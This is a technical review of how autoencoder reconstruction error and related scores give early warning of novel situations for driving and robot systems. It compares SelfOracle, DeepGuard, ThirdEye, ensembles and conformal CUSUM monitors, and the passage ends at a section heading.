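# Early warning of novel situations from trends in autoencoder reconstruction error

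## What reconstruction error is and what counts as an early warning

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds the input from the compressed form. The reconstruction error is the difference between the input and the rebuilt version. If engineers train the network on data from ordinary operation, such as images of a familiar road or readings from a healthy engine, the error usually stays low on similar data and rises on different data. A monitor can compute the error continuously while a car, robot or engine runs, and treat a high value as a sign that the machine is in a new situation. Early-warning methods also follow the error over time and try to raise an alarm before the new situation becomes dangerous.

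Such monitors exist because most neural networks produce an answer for any input. A network trained to steer a car returns a steering angle even for a photograph of a kitchen. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) points out that many of the networks that classify objects for autonomous vehicles cannot detect when an object belongs to no class in their training data. Inputs unlike the training data are usually called out-of-distribution, or OOD. An anomaly score is any number meant to rise as inputs become less like the training data, and reconstruction error is one of several such scores.

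### How the network learns to rebuild its input

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns the input into a shorter list of numbers called the code, and a decoder, which turns the code into an output the same size as the input. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, used a small one for images of handwritten digits. It takes in 784 pixel values, passes them through three layers of 50 units each, and puts out 784 values. Rausch and colleagues trained it on 30,000 digit images in batches of 1,024, going through the whole set 3,000 times. For each batch, the network rebuilds the images, and the training program measures how far the results are from the originals and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the difference.

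The usual measure of the difference is the mean squared error. For an input x and its reconstruction y, Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, write it as

MSE(x, y) = (1/K) · Σ (x[k] − y[k])²,

where K is the number of pixels, x[k] and y[k] are the intensities of pixel k in the two images, and the sum runs over all K pixels. For an engine, sensor values take the place of pixels. Squaring makes large misses count for much more than small ones: a pixel that is off by 0.5 adds 25 times as much as a pixel that is off by 0.1. Some monitors do without the squaring. The one that *Enhancing Rover Mobility Monitoring* (2024) describes for NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars adds up the absolute differences instead.

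The size of the error depends on the units of the input, so a value of 35 may be alarming in one system and impossible in another. The formula also treats every pixel alike. Chen and colleagues made two altered copies of a road image, one with random noise added and one with the brightness raised. The two copies had nearly the same mean squared error against the original (91.7 and 90.6), but the brightened copy was far closer to the original on a measure of structural similarity.

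The encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) maps each input to a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code, usually by giving a mean and a variance for each number in the code. The decoder then rebuilds the input from a sample of that distribution. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) that grows as the encoder's distributions move away from a standard bell curve. The penalty keeps the codes close together, so that neighbouring codes decode to similar reconstructions. After training, a novelty detector can use the reconstruction error alone. The VAE monitor in *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (2021) does this, scoring each camera image by the mean squared error between the image and its reconstruction.

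Either network can be expected to reconstruct unfamiliar inputs badly, because fifty numbers cannot describe every possible image of 784 pixels. They can describe handwritten digits fairly well because digits have a lot in common, and training pushes the network to use its limited capacity on those common features. An image with other features has no good code, and the decoder, trained only on digits, tends to return something too much like a digit. Poor reconstruction is not guaranteed, however, because the training objective has no term that enforces it, and some novel inputs come out well.

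### One image, one threshold

A designer turns the error into a decision by picking a threshold, the score above which the monitor treats an input as novel. The designer normally sets it from errors recorded under nominal conditions, meaning the ordinary conditions that the training data represent. Rausch and colleagues trace the basic scheme to Japkowicz and colleagues, who published it in 1995 and based the threshold on the largest error on any training example.

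Richter and Roy (2017) applied the idea to robot navigation in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*. Their robot steered by camera and used a neural network to help it avoid collisions. An autoencoder trained on the same kind of images reconstructed each new one. When the error was low, the robot relied on the collision network and drove 50% faster than a cautious baseline policy. When the error was high, it switched to the cautious behaviour and saved the new images as further training data. In a doctoral thesis from the same year, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, Richter adds that the system could start with no training and become familiar with more environments as it drove.

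According to Chen and colleagues, the platform was a model race car in a hallway, and the threshold was the 99th percentile of the training errors, which keeps one odd training image from determining the limit. Rausch and colleagues later repeated a test that Richter and Roy had run on their detector, with digits as the familiar images and letters in unusual fonts as the novel ones. All 100 test digits fell below the threshold and all 100 letters above it. But the digits and letters are an easy case, as is the hallway, and Richter and Roy expected the pixel-by-pixel error to work less well where the training images vary more, as they do on real roads.

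The same rule is still in use. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes input monitoring with autoencoders as comparing each error with a fixed threshold. *Continual Reinforcement Learning via Autoencoder-Driven Task and New Environment Recognition* (2025) applies the rule to game-playing agents. Each learned policy has its own autoencoder. Once per episode, at the start, the system picks the policy whose autoencoder gives the lowest error, or starts training a new policy if no error is below its threshold.

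None of this involves a trend. Richter and Roy's rule classifies an image the same way whether the last fifty errors were flat or climbing steadily, and it can react only once an image is novel. That may well be soon enough for a small robot that can slow down within a metre, but a car at motorway speed or an engine in flight needs earlier warning.

### From the start of a change to the harm

How much notice a method gives depends on where its alarm falls in a sequence of events. In a gradual case the sequence looks like this:

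1. **Onset.** The change begins: fog starts to form, or a bearing starts to wear.
2. **Rise.** The reconstruction error starts to climb above its nominal level.
3. **Forecast crossing.** A forecast of the error exceeds the threshold while the current error is still below it.
4. **Crossing.** The error itself exceeds the threshold.
5. **Harm.** The car leaves the road, or the engine fails.

The detection delay is the time from onset to alarm, and the lead time is the time from alarm to harm. The physical situation determines the total time from onset to harm, so a better detector can increase the lead time only by shortening the detection delay.

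It can be very short. Cerveira, Domingos and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring lead times for failure prediction*, measured it for a server by injecting faults into its hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer. They flipped bits in the processor's registers to imitate hardware faults and planted bugs in the code to imitate software faults. Hardware faults that led to a failure took 594 milliseconds on average to do so, and software faults took 54 seconds. The fastest failure came 0.7 milliseconds after the fault. A detector with a delay of half a second would leave less than a tenth of a second, on average, to act on a hardware fault, and the lead time has to cover the countermeasure as well as the computation. Cerveira and colleagues therefore want designers to measure this interval before they build any predictor. (They use "lead time" for the whole interval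 from fault to failure, which is the most that a perfect predictor could achieve. Counted from the alarm, as here, lead times are always shorter, and figures from different papers are comparable only if they start from the same moment.)

The method also has a window, which is the number of recent scores it uses to average, test or fit a curve, and a horizon, which is the number of time steps ahead it forecasts. Both ideas are older than their use with autoencoders. *Proactive Fault Management* (Salfner, 2012), a lecture on computer failures, shows a data window that ends at the present and a prediction that lies beyond it. One technique in the lecture fits a model to past measurements, extends a failure indicator into the future, and predicts failure at the time the indicator reaches a threshold. This technique suits memory leaks, since free memory shrinks steadily before anything breaks.

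In an invented example, a car's camera delivers 20 frames a second. Fog starts to form at 0 seconds. The error starts to rise at 1 second, climbs in a straight line and crosses the threshold at 4 seconds. The car leaves the road at 6 seconds. A plain threshold test has a detection delay of 4 seconds and a lead time of 2 seconds. Suppose the monitor instead fits a straight line to the last 20 errors and extends it 30 frames, or 1.5 seconds, ahead. If the errors contain no noise, the forecast reaches the threshold at 2.5 seconds, and the lead time grows to 3.5 seconds.

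A horizon of 80 frames (four seconds) would not move the alarm back to 0 seconds. The fitted line is flat until the error starts to rise at 1 second, and a flat line stays below the threshold however far the monitor extends it. With real, noisy errors, a long horizon can also cause false alarms, because a line fitted to a chance rise may cross the threshold when extended over 80 frames. If a truck pulls out of a side road, the error may jump from normal to far above the threshold between one frame and the next, leaving no earlier trend from which to forecast the crossing.

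### Detecting sooner is not the same as forecasting

Authors use "early warning" and "prediction" for methods that do rather different things.

Some methods detect a change sooner by averaging the scores over a window or accumulating small excesses from frame to frame, which makes a modest but persistent rise stand out from the noise. They can raise an alarm before the error crosses the single-frame threshold, but they are still detecting a change that has already happened.

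Forecasting the score means estimating what the error will be some steps from now, as in the fog example, and raising the alarm when that estimate crosses the threshold. Unlike change detection, this assumes that the error will keep behaving as it has within the window.

A model can also predict the next sensor readings and score those, or skip the anomaly score and predict the harm itself, such as an accident. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Kuhn and colleagues that predicts a self-driving car's disengagements, the moments when automated driving ends, by learning from the sequences that preceded past ones. Richter and Roy's robot used a neural network to predict collisions, and it used an autoencoder only to decide whether to trust those predictions.

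The difference matters because, as Ferreira and colleagues stress, some out-of-distribution inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are not. Even a perfect forecast of reconstruction error predicts only how unfamiliar the inputs will be, so it gives lead time only when harm follows.

### What a false-alarm rate of 0.5% means

More warning usually costs more false alarms, and the cost is easy to understate. Take a threshold that 0.5% of normal frames exceed. At 20 frames a second, an hour contains 72,000 frames, and 0.5% of them is 360. A driver would get a warning every ten seconds on a road with nothing wrong. The general conversion is

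exceedances per hour = 3,600 × frames per second × share of normal frames above the threshold.

At the same frame rate, Richter and Roy's 99th percentile threshold would give 720 exceedances an hour. *Enhancing Rover Mobility Monitoring* uses the 99.9th percentile for Curiosity to limit the number of samples that need close investigation, and that threshold would give 72. For one exceedance an hour, a designer would need a threshold that only one normal frame in 72,000 exceeds, and estimating it takes a great many normal frames. These figures assume that new normal data behave like the training data. If the autoencoder reconstructs its training images a little better than new ones, the true rates are higher.

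The same percentage can be acceptable in a slower system. At one reading a minute, 0.5% means about one exceedance every three hours and twenty minutes, and at one decision per episode, it means one every 200 episodes. A false-alarm rate therefore needs a unit, such as per frame, per window, per run or per hour.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) scores monitors on whole runs of a robot's task. On a sorting task, the PCA-kmeans monitor caught 93% of the failed runs with a detection time of 0.15, where lower means earlier, while logpZO caught 57% with a detection time of 0.48. But PCA-kmeans also raised an alarm in 80% of the successful runs, compared with 23% for logpZO. Its earlier detections therefore don't show that it is the better early-warning monitor, because a monitor that raises an alarm in nearly every run will also raise one early in the failed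 runs.

The figure of 360 exceedances an hour overstates the number of separate alarms the driver would face. Neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so when low sun or a wet patch of road pushes the error over the threshold, it tends to stay there until the car has passed. If a typical episode lasts a second and a half, it accounts for 30 exceedances in a row, and the 360 exceedances amount to 12 alarms. If each frame's error were independent of the last, there would be about 358. The count also depends on the merging rule, such as treating exceedances less than two seconds apart as one alarm, so a paper that reports alarms per hour has to state its rule.

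Clustering also makes it less effective to require several exceedances in a row before sounding an alarm. Suppose the monitor requires three. If frames were independent, the chance that three given frames all exceed the threshold would be 0.005³, or about one in eight million, and false alarms would occur less than once in a hundred hours. When exceedances come in clusters of 30 frames, the rule delays each of the 12 false alarms per hour by a tenth of a second and removes none of them.

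## Averaging the error to warn before a simulated car leaves the road

Richter and Roy's robot checked each image separately, so a single odd frame could trigger its cautious behaviour. SelfOracle, a monitor for cars that steer by camera, averages the error over several frames before comparing it with a threshold. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues tested it in the Udacity simulator, where a neural network drives a car alone around a closed track (*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2020). They wanted to predict when the car would hit an object or leave the road.

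### Fitting a curve to the errors of sunny driving

Stocco and colleagues first drove ten laps of each of three tracks themselves, in sunshine and at no more than 30 miles per hour. They used the 124,638 camera images from those laps to train the steering networks and the autoencoders. Of the five types of reconstruction network they tried, a VAE with a code of two numbers caught the most crashes and departures.

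They then ran the trained autoencoder over the normal images, recorded the error on each one, and fitted a Gamma distribution to the results. This is a smooth curve for quantities that are never negative and that have a long tail of high values. Its height at error x is

f(x) = β^α / Γ(α) · x^(α−1) · e^(−βx),

where α controls the shape of the curve, β controls its width, and Γ(α) is a constant that makes the area under the curve equal 1. The fitting procedure picks the α and β that make the recorded errors most probable.

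This curve was chosen because the sum of the squared pixel errors should follow a Gamma distribution if each pixel's error follows a bell curve. The match is only rough in practice, because an exact one requires the errors to be independent and similar in size, and errors in neighbouring pixels of a road image tend to be correlated.

The designer now chooses an acceptable false-alarm level ε. The threshold θ is the error that a share ε of the fitted curve exceeds:

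θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε),

where F(x) is the share of the curve below x. In one example from Stocco and colleagues, α is 15 and β is 392, which makes the mean error 15/392, or 0.038. The threshold is then 0.056 for ε = 5% and 0.065 for ε = 1%.

Counting the recorded errors above a threshold, as Richter and Roy did for their 99th percentile, works less well for very rare alarms. If no recorded error exceeds the threshold, counting gives a false-alarm rate of zero, which is too low. The fitted curve gives a small positive rate instead, but that rate is accurate only if the curve fits well in the far tail, where there are few errors to check it against.

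### The average lags behind a rising error

While the car drives, SelfOracle takes the mean of the last k errors and raises an alarm if the mean exceeds θ. Averaging keeps one strange frame, such as a flash of glare, from setting off an alarm. The filter is a moving average, since every error has the same weight, 1/k. Stocco and colleagues call it an autoregressive filter, although autoregressive models predict the next value of a series as a weighted sum of past values.

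The price is a delay. Suppose the error rises steadily by s per frame, so that at frame t it equals a + s·t. The last k errors are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k − 1 frames old, and their average age is (k − 1)/2 frames. Their mean is therefore

a + s · (t − (k − 1)/2),

which is the value that the error itself had (k − 1)/2 frames earlier. With the same threshold, an alarm based on the average comes (k − 1)/2 frames later than one based on the raw error. For k = 15 at ten frames a second, that is 0.7 seconds, in which a car at 30 miles per hour covers about nine metres. Stocco and colleagues found that the choice of k made little difference to their results between 4 and 15, a range in which the lag grows from 0.15 to 0.7 seconds.

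Averaging can trigger an alarm earlier only if the designer also lowers the threshold, which is possible because the average varies less than single errors do. On the fitted curve from the example, 5% of single errors exceed 0.056. If the errors were independent, 5% of ten-error averages would exceed 0.0435. If the underlying error climbs from 0.038 by 0.0005 per frame, it reaches 0.056 after about 35 frames. The ten-error average takes about 40 frames to reach 0.056, but only about 15 to reach 0.0435.

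SelfOracle, as Stocco and colleagues describe it, sets its threshold from single-frame errors but applies it to averaged errors. It therefore suppresses isolated outliers but does not raise the alarm any earlier. Lowering the threshold would also help less on a real road than in this example, because neighbouring frames share most of their content and much of their error.

SelfOracle averages recent errors and does not extrapolate, although Stocco and colleagues write of a trend in the car's confidence. When the error is rising, a moving average lies below the latest value, while a forecast would lie above it. Unlike SelfOracle, another method fits a curve to the error and extends it, and later work by some of SelfOracle's authors forecasts safety metrics.

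### Seventy-two drives

The test used three steering networks: Nvidia's DAVE-2 and two open-source models (Epoch and Chauffeur). Each network drove two laps of each of the three tracks in each of eight conditions, for a total of 72 drives. The conditions were the sunshine of the training laps, a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-night cycle combined with each kind of weather. The camera delivered about 10 to 13 frames a second. When the car crashed or left the road, the simulator put it back on the track and the drive continued.

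Stocco and colleagues scored the recorded images after the drives, in windows of 30 frames, so no one braked or took over in response to an alarm. They set aside the 50 frames before each crash or departure as a reaction period, the time a real car would have for countermeasures. An alarm counted as predicting the event only if it came in the 30-frame window just before that period. A successful warning therefore came 51 to 80 frames ahead, which is roughly five to eight seconds at ten frames a second and four to six at 13. An alarm ten seconds ahead would have counted as false.

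The full dataset contains 765 crashes and departures, but the VAE's results cover only 526. The others presumably came too soon after an earlier event to leave room for the windows, since Stocco and colleagues also discarded the 60 frames after each event. The VAE's totals over all three networks were as follows.

| | 5% setting | 1% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Events predicted | 405 of 526 (77%) | 294 of 526 (56%) |
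| False-alarm windows in bad weather or darkness | 1,027 | 619 |
| Share of counted safe windows in bad weather or darkness | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| Precision (share of alarms that preceded an event) | 28% | 32% |
| Share of counted safe windows in sunshine | 4.6% | 0.2% |

At the 5% setting, about five in seven alarms were false. The stricter setting removed 40% of the false alarms but also 27% of the correct ones, so precision hardly improved.

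The 77% is a share of events, the 11.9% and 4.6% are shares of windows, and the 5% in the setting's name is a share of single frames under the fitted curve. Stocco and colleagues treat the closeness of 4.6% to 5% as evidence that the Gamma curve fits, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because a rate per 30-frame window need not match a rate per frame. For example, if frames were independent, the monitor did no averaging, and 5% of frames exceeded the threshold, 79% of windows would contain at least one frame above it.

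The counting rule matters even more. Once a false alarm has started, Stocco and colleagues leave out the windows directly after it that are also above the threshold, reasoning that the car would already be reacting. The number of windows this removed can be estimated from their totals. At the 1% setting, another autoencoder raised no alarms, so all 16,242 of its safe windows were counted. The VAE's total at the 5% setting was 8,649. If the missing 7,593 windows were all repeats, as the rule implies, the VAE was above its threshold in 8,620 safe windows, or 53% of them. The same calculation for the 1% setting gives 31%.

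A monitor that was in alarm for a random 53% of the time would be in alarm before about half of the events. SelfOracle's 77% is better than that, but by much less than a comparison with 11.9% suggests.

The 16,242 windows amount to 10 to 14 hours of driving, depending on the frame rate. At the 5% setting, the VAE raised 75 to 100 separate false alarms per hour in bad weather or darkness, lasting 20 to 25 seconds on average. In sunshine it raised at most 55 to 72 an hour, and only two or three at the 1% setting. A driver might tolerate two or three an hour, but the 1% setting misses 44% of the events.

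Stocco and colleagues attribute the higher rate in bad weather to the mild stretches, when the images were already unusual but the car could still handle the conditions. The VAE correctly flags these scenes as unfamiliar, but its reconstruction error doesn't measure whether the steering network can handle them.

The results also depended heavily on how well the Gamma curve fitted. An LSTM, a recurrent network that predicts the current frame from the preceding ones, was one of the alternatives to the VAE. Its error score was about as informative as the VAE's, with an area under the precision–recall curve (a measure that covers all possible thresholds) of 0.329, slightly above the VAE's 0.320. But the fitted curve put the LSTM's threshold much too high, so at the 5% setting it predicted only 50 of 513 events and raised no false alarms in sunshine.

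### The claim of six seconds

According to the paper's abstract, SelfOracle predicts 77% of misbehaviours up to six seconds in advance, but the two figures come from different tests. Stocco and colleagues obtained the 77% with a fixed reaction period of 50 frames. The six seconds come from a test in which they varied the reaction period up to 60 frames and measured the area under the precision–recall curve. Sixty frames last six seconds at ten frames a second, but 4.6 seconds at 13 frames a second.

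In that second test, accuracy barely fell as the reaction period grew, which surprised Stocco and colleagues. They suggest that the simulated conditions may be part of the reason. The simulator faded rain, snow, fog and darkness in and out smoothly, in 60-second loops. Rain, for example, ranged from 100 to 10,000 particles per second. If the rain increases steadily for half of each loop, it changes by only a fifth of its full range in the six seconds before a crash. A monitor that detects heavy rain will therefore do almost as well six seconds ahead as two, even if it has no information about the crash itself.

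A later experiment supports this explanation. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested SelfOracle one, two and three seconds before each failure. In extreme weather and darkness, it caught 100%, 96% and 89% of failures, respectively. They also tested it on steering networks with deliberate faults, driving in sunshine with no bad weather building up. It caught 82%, 49% and 41% of those failures at the same intervals.

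The six-second warning therefore applies to slow changes in the weather, and a sudden hazard would not give such advance notice. Even for weather, the warning's usefulness depends on the response. Slowing down at the first sign of heavy rain is sensible whether or not a crash is six seconds away, but a driver who has to take over at once needs a more specific alarm.

### Retraining the detector on its own false alarms

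Many of the false alarms in sunshine come from scenes that are normal but rare in the training images, so the autoencoder was trained on few examples of them. One remedy is to collect such scenes while the car drives and retrain the autoencoder on them. This needs no labels, since each image is its own target.

It is difficult to tell a harmless unfamiliar image from a dangerous one. Stocco and Tonella, in *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*, keep an image for retraining if its error is above the threshold but the car seems to be driving well. They tried two signs of good driving. One was the car's distance from the centre of the road, with a limit of 1.5 metres. The other was the steering network's uncertainty, which they measured by running the network many times on the same image with randomly chosen units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) and taking the spread of the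 steering angles.

In the first trial, on one track, retraining cut the number of false-alarm frames from 65 to 1 in sunshine and from 143 to 13 in light rain, where the rate fell from 13.5% of frames to about 1%. The car failed only twice in light rain, and the detector caught both failures before and after retraining, but that is too few to show whether retraining made the detector less sensitive.

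*Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, a larger 2021 study by Stocco and Tonella, covered all three tracks. It weighted each image in the retraining by its reconstruction error, so the worst-rebuilt images had the most influence. The benefit of retraining depended on the size of the code. With SelfOracle's original two-number code, retraining cut the average count of false-alarm frames per track in sunshine from 156 to 63 when images were chosen by steering uncertainty, and to 60 when they were chosen by road position. A 16-number code with the standard VAE training objective hardly helped before retraining, with an average of 149 such frames, but retraining cut that to 11 and 3, respectively.

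The retrained detectors also predicted failures better. In rain that grew heavier until the car failed, the 16-number version caught 91% of failures three seconds ahead after retraining, up from 73%, and its precision rose from 70% to about 90%. The monitor averaged the error over one second, or about 13 frames, which by the formula above delays the signal by roughly half a second. Results were similar for predictions one to three seconds ahead and got worse beyond four.

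This is a good result, but the test conditions were favourable because the detectors were retrained on sunny images and then tested on rain. On a real road, the images recorded while the car drives well may include the early stages of a harmful change. Suppose dirt builds up on the camera over several weeks. At first the car steers normally, so the system treats the slightly blurred images as false alarms, retrains on them and recomputes the threshold. The following week's images are a little worse, but only a little unusual compared with the new training data. By the time the dirt is thick enough to cause steering errors, the reconstruction error may be close to normal.

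Stocco and Tonella describe this risk in both papers. If the car behaves reasonably on inputs that the monitor should flag, retraining on them can make the monitor less sensitive to similar inputs later. They saw no sign of this in their experiments, but they did not retrain repeatedly while one condition slowly got worse. They recommend keeping an archive of older images, which helps the monitor continue to reconstruct those images well but would not stop it from learning to reconstruct the dirty ones too. A frozen copy of the original monitor might still detect the change, since its error would keep rising, but a designer would then have to decide which of the two monitors to rely on.

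### Braking when the error is high

SelfOracle's test ends when it raises the alarm. DeepGuard (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) uses the same simulator, kind of moving filter and Gamma threshold, but also responds according to the size of the error. Between 0.05 and 0.059, it waits for the episode to pass or warns the driver that the car is leaving its lane. Between 0.059 and 0.069, it slows the car down. At 0.069 and above, it applies the emergency brake and hands control to the driver. Hussain and colleagues describe this as a response to rising trends, but the rules use the level of the error, not its slope.

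With a VAE, DeepGuard predicted 80% of the events on Epoch, 84% on DAVE-2 and 94% on Chauffeur, and its interventions prevented about nine in ten of those it predicted. It therefore averted between 71% and 85% of all events, depending on the steering network. These results are more useful than a score on recorded images because they show that many alarms came early enough for a simulated car to respond. However, precision was only 26% to 40%. The simulated tracks had no other traffic, but braking for a false alarm in traffic can cause an accident.

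Hussain and colleagues also conclude that DeepGuard outperforms SelfOracle, but its higher percentages may reflect differences in the evaluations more than a better detector. Their SelfOracle figures are identical to those in the 2020 paper, while DeepGuard's come from new drives with different numbers of events. DeepGuard's alarms also didn't have to leave a fixed reaction period, so it could get credit for later alarms than SelfOracle could.

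### Monitors that use the steering network

SelfOracle checks only the camera image, so it can miss failures caused by a faulty steering network, such as when the car leaves a sunny road that the autoencoder reconstructs well. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) developed *ThirdEye* for such cases. It computes an attention map for each frame, showing how strongly each pixel influences the steering angle. In normal driving, the influence tends to be concentrated on the edges of the road, but before a failure it often spreads to the background. ThirdEye turns each map into a single score, such as the average change from one map to the next, and compares the score with a threshold from a fitted distribution.

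On more than 70 simulated drives with over 350 failures, ThirdEye predicted up to 98% of failures as much as three seconds ahead, 30% more than SelfOracle. The gap was widest for steering networks with deliberate faults, where ThirdEye predicted 85% more failures on average.

Two years later, Grewal and colleagues compared both monitors with two methods that estimate the steering network's uncertainty, Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble. A deep ensemble is a group of networks that share a design but start training from different random values. If the networks disagree about the steering angle, the input is probably unfamiliar. The test set held 265 failures in extreme weather, moderate weather, and sunshine with faulty steering networks. Each monitor used the threshold setting that suited it best. The table gives averages over the three groups, in percent.

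| Monitor | Precision | Recall, 1 s ahead | Recall, 2 s ahead | Recall, 3 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 60 | 94 | 79 | 64 |
| ThirdEye | 24 | 93 | 89 | 82 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 37 | 98 | 95 | 83 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78 | 100 | 97 | 84 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96 | 100 | 99 | 84 |

Recall is the share of failures that the monitor predicted. SelfOracle falls behind the others as the warning time grows, mainly because of the faulty networks. In extreme weather, its average recall was 95% and its precision 72%, compared with 94% and 19% for ThirdEye. On the combined score that Grewal and colleagues prefer, which gives recall much more weight than precision, SelfOracle scored higher than ThirdEye over the whole test, 75 to 66. The 2022 comparison had favoured ThirdEye, but the later one calculated its window lengths from each drive's actual frame rate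 and let SelfOracle use a stricter threshold, so the ranking of the two monitors seems to depend on such choices.

The evidence is stronger that the ensembles outperformed SelfOracle. They had higher average recall and precision, and their advantage in the combined score was statistically significant. An ensemble of five was also faster, at 2.5 milliseconds per image against 12.8 for SelfOracle, while ThirdEye took about a hundred times as long as the ensembles. SelfOracle's 60% precision here does not show that it had improved since 2020, when its precision was 28%, because precision depends on how much safe driving a test contains, and Grewal and colleagues measured false alarms on one sunny drive per group.

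The ensembles caught most of the failures caused by faulty steering networks, even though they had no access to the inside of the network that was driving. Grewal and colleagues had to train new networks for the ensembles, which then scored existing drives. The ensembles presumably caught these failures because a car drifting towards the edge of the road produces unusual images, for which healthy networks give different outputs. If so, much of the ensembles' advantage on these drives comes from interpreting the images better, and an autoencoder might in principle detect the same unusual images.

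All of these tests use one car on an empty track. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) tested in traffic, using Baidu's Apollo driving software in the CARLA simulator. They argue that a collision can result from the way perception, prediction, planning and control interact, even when no single input looks anomalous. Their monitor reads the messages from all four modules over a series of frames and estimates the risk of a collision within a set number of seconds. Unlike an autoencoder, it must be trained on recorded collisions.

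Cheng and colleagues set every monitor to raise false alarms on 5% of safe frames. At that rate, their monitor recognised 37.8 percentage points more of the frames that preceded a collision than the best competitor in one scenario, and 29.8 points more in another. The median warning times were 4.2 and 2.8 seconds. But 5% is a high false-alarm rate for a car, because at ten frames a second it amounts to 1,800 falsely flagged frames per hour of safe driving.

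## Accumulating evidence over frames with a controlled false-alarm rate

SelfOracle's moving average drops every error older than its window, and the reliability of its false-alarm rate depends on how well the Gamma curve used to set its threshold fits the normal errors. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) presents a monitor that compares each reconstruction error with a stored list of normal errors and keeps a running total of the evidence that something has changed, so it needs neither a window nor a fitted curve. Cai and Koutsoukos tested it in the CARLA driving simulator, mainly on a car that has to brake for a stopped vehicle while the rain gets heavier.

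### Turning errors into bets

The monitor first converts each error into a p-value, which is the share of normal errors that are at least as large:

p = (number of calibration errors ≥ the new error) / (number of calibration errors).

The calibration errors come from 2,040 images of normal driving that Cai and Koutsoukos kept out of the VAE's training, because a VAE usually reconstructs its training images slightly better than new ones. If 20 of the 2,040 errors are at least as large as a new image's error, that image's conformal p-value, p, is about 0.01. A normal image's error is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration errors, so about 1% of normal images will have a p-value that low, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

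A single p-value of 0.01 means little at 20 frames a second, since normal driving produces one every five seconds. Several together are stronger evidence. To combine them, the monitor places an imaginary bet that the p-values will be small. The gambler starts with one unit of money and multiplies it, for each p-value, by

c · p^(c−1),

where c is a number between 0 and 1. With c = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average factor is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. The gambler's money is then a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The chance that it ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1 in 100, provided that the p-values are independent as well as evenly spread.

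The best c depends on how small the p-values turn out to be, which the designer doesn't know in advance. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore average over all values of c. For N p-values, the result is

M = ∫₀¹ [c · p₁^(c−1)] · [c · p₂^(c−1)] · … · [c · p_N^(c−1)] dc.

M is about 0.2 for ten p-values of 0.5, 38 for ten of 0.1, and about 180 million for ten of 0.01. If the new error is larger than every calibration error, p is zero and M is infinite. The usual remedy is to count the new error as one of the calibration errors, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/2,041 here.

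The last step is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Because M can be so large, the braking experiment adds up its natural logarithm:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln M_t − d).

The allowance d pulls the total towards zero during normal driving, and the maximum stops it from going below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h and then resets S to zero. In one tested setting, with N = 10, d is 6 and h is 156. A frame with ten p-values of 0.01 has a ln M of 19 and adds 13 to the total, so 12 such frames trigger an alarm. Ten such frames, perhaps from a passing road sign, would bring the total only to 130. If the p-values then returned to about 0.5, the total would fall to zero in less than a second.

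### Neighbouring frames are not separate evidence

The guarantee on the bet depends on the data being exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally probable. Video frames are not exchangeable, because each looks much like the one before it. Suppose the VAE reconstructs a certain road sign poorly, so that p is 0.1 for the 20 frames (one second) in which the sign is visible. If the gambler bets once per frame with c = 0.5, the money grows by a factor of 1.58 per frame, or about 9,500 over the full second. Growth that large would be extremely rare with independent p-values, but here it would happen at every such sign.

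Cai and Koutsoukos avoid this by betting within a frame. For each frame, the monitor draws N codes from the VAE encoder's distribution, decodes them into N slightly different reconstructions, and computes an error and a p-value for each. The order of the draws is arbitrary, so the N reconstructions are exchangeable. The bet restarts at each frame, so M never multiplies evidence from successive frames.

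They concluded in 2020 that the N p-values of a normal frame are therefore independent and evenly spread. *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) corrected this mistake. All N reconstructions come from the distribution for one image, while the calibration errors come from many images, so if that one image is slightly hard to reconstruct, all N p-values are low.

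The effect on false alarms can be large. In the extreme case, the N reconstructions are almost identical, so drawing ten of them repeats one p-value ten times. One normal frame in ten then has an M above 38, whereas if M were a fair bet, at most one in 38 would. One normal frame in a hundred has an M above 180 million. Reconstructions from real VAEs fall between this case and full independence.

CUSUM also adds up evidence from successive frames, so the similarity between neighbouring frames becomes a problem again at that stage. A large enough allowance and threshold can compensate for it, but then the false-alarm rate depends on how the designer tunes them, and the theory of fair bets no longer guarantees it.

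The same two papers test a second detector that bets across frames. It uses deep support vector data description (SVDD), a network trained to map normal images close to a single point, and its anomaly score is the distance from that point. SVDD can't generate several versions of an image, so the detector combines the p-values of the last N frames. Cai and Koutsoukos set N to 10 in their example because they found that the average correlation between scores fell below 0.1 beyond nine frames. But ten consecutive frames are still close together in time. Taking every tenth frame would give more nearly independent p-values, but it would slow the response.

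### Braking in heavier rain than the training images showed

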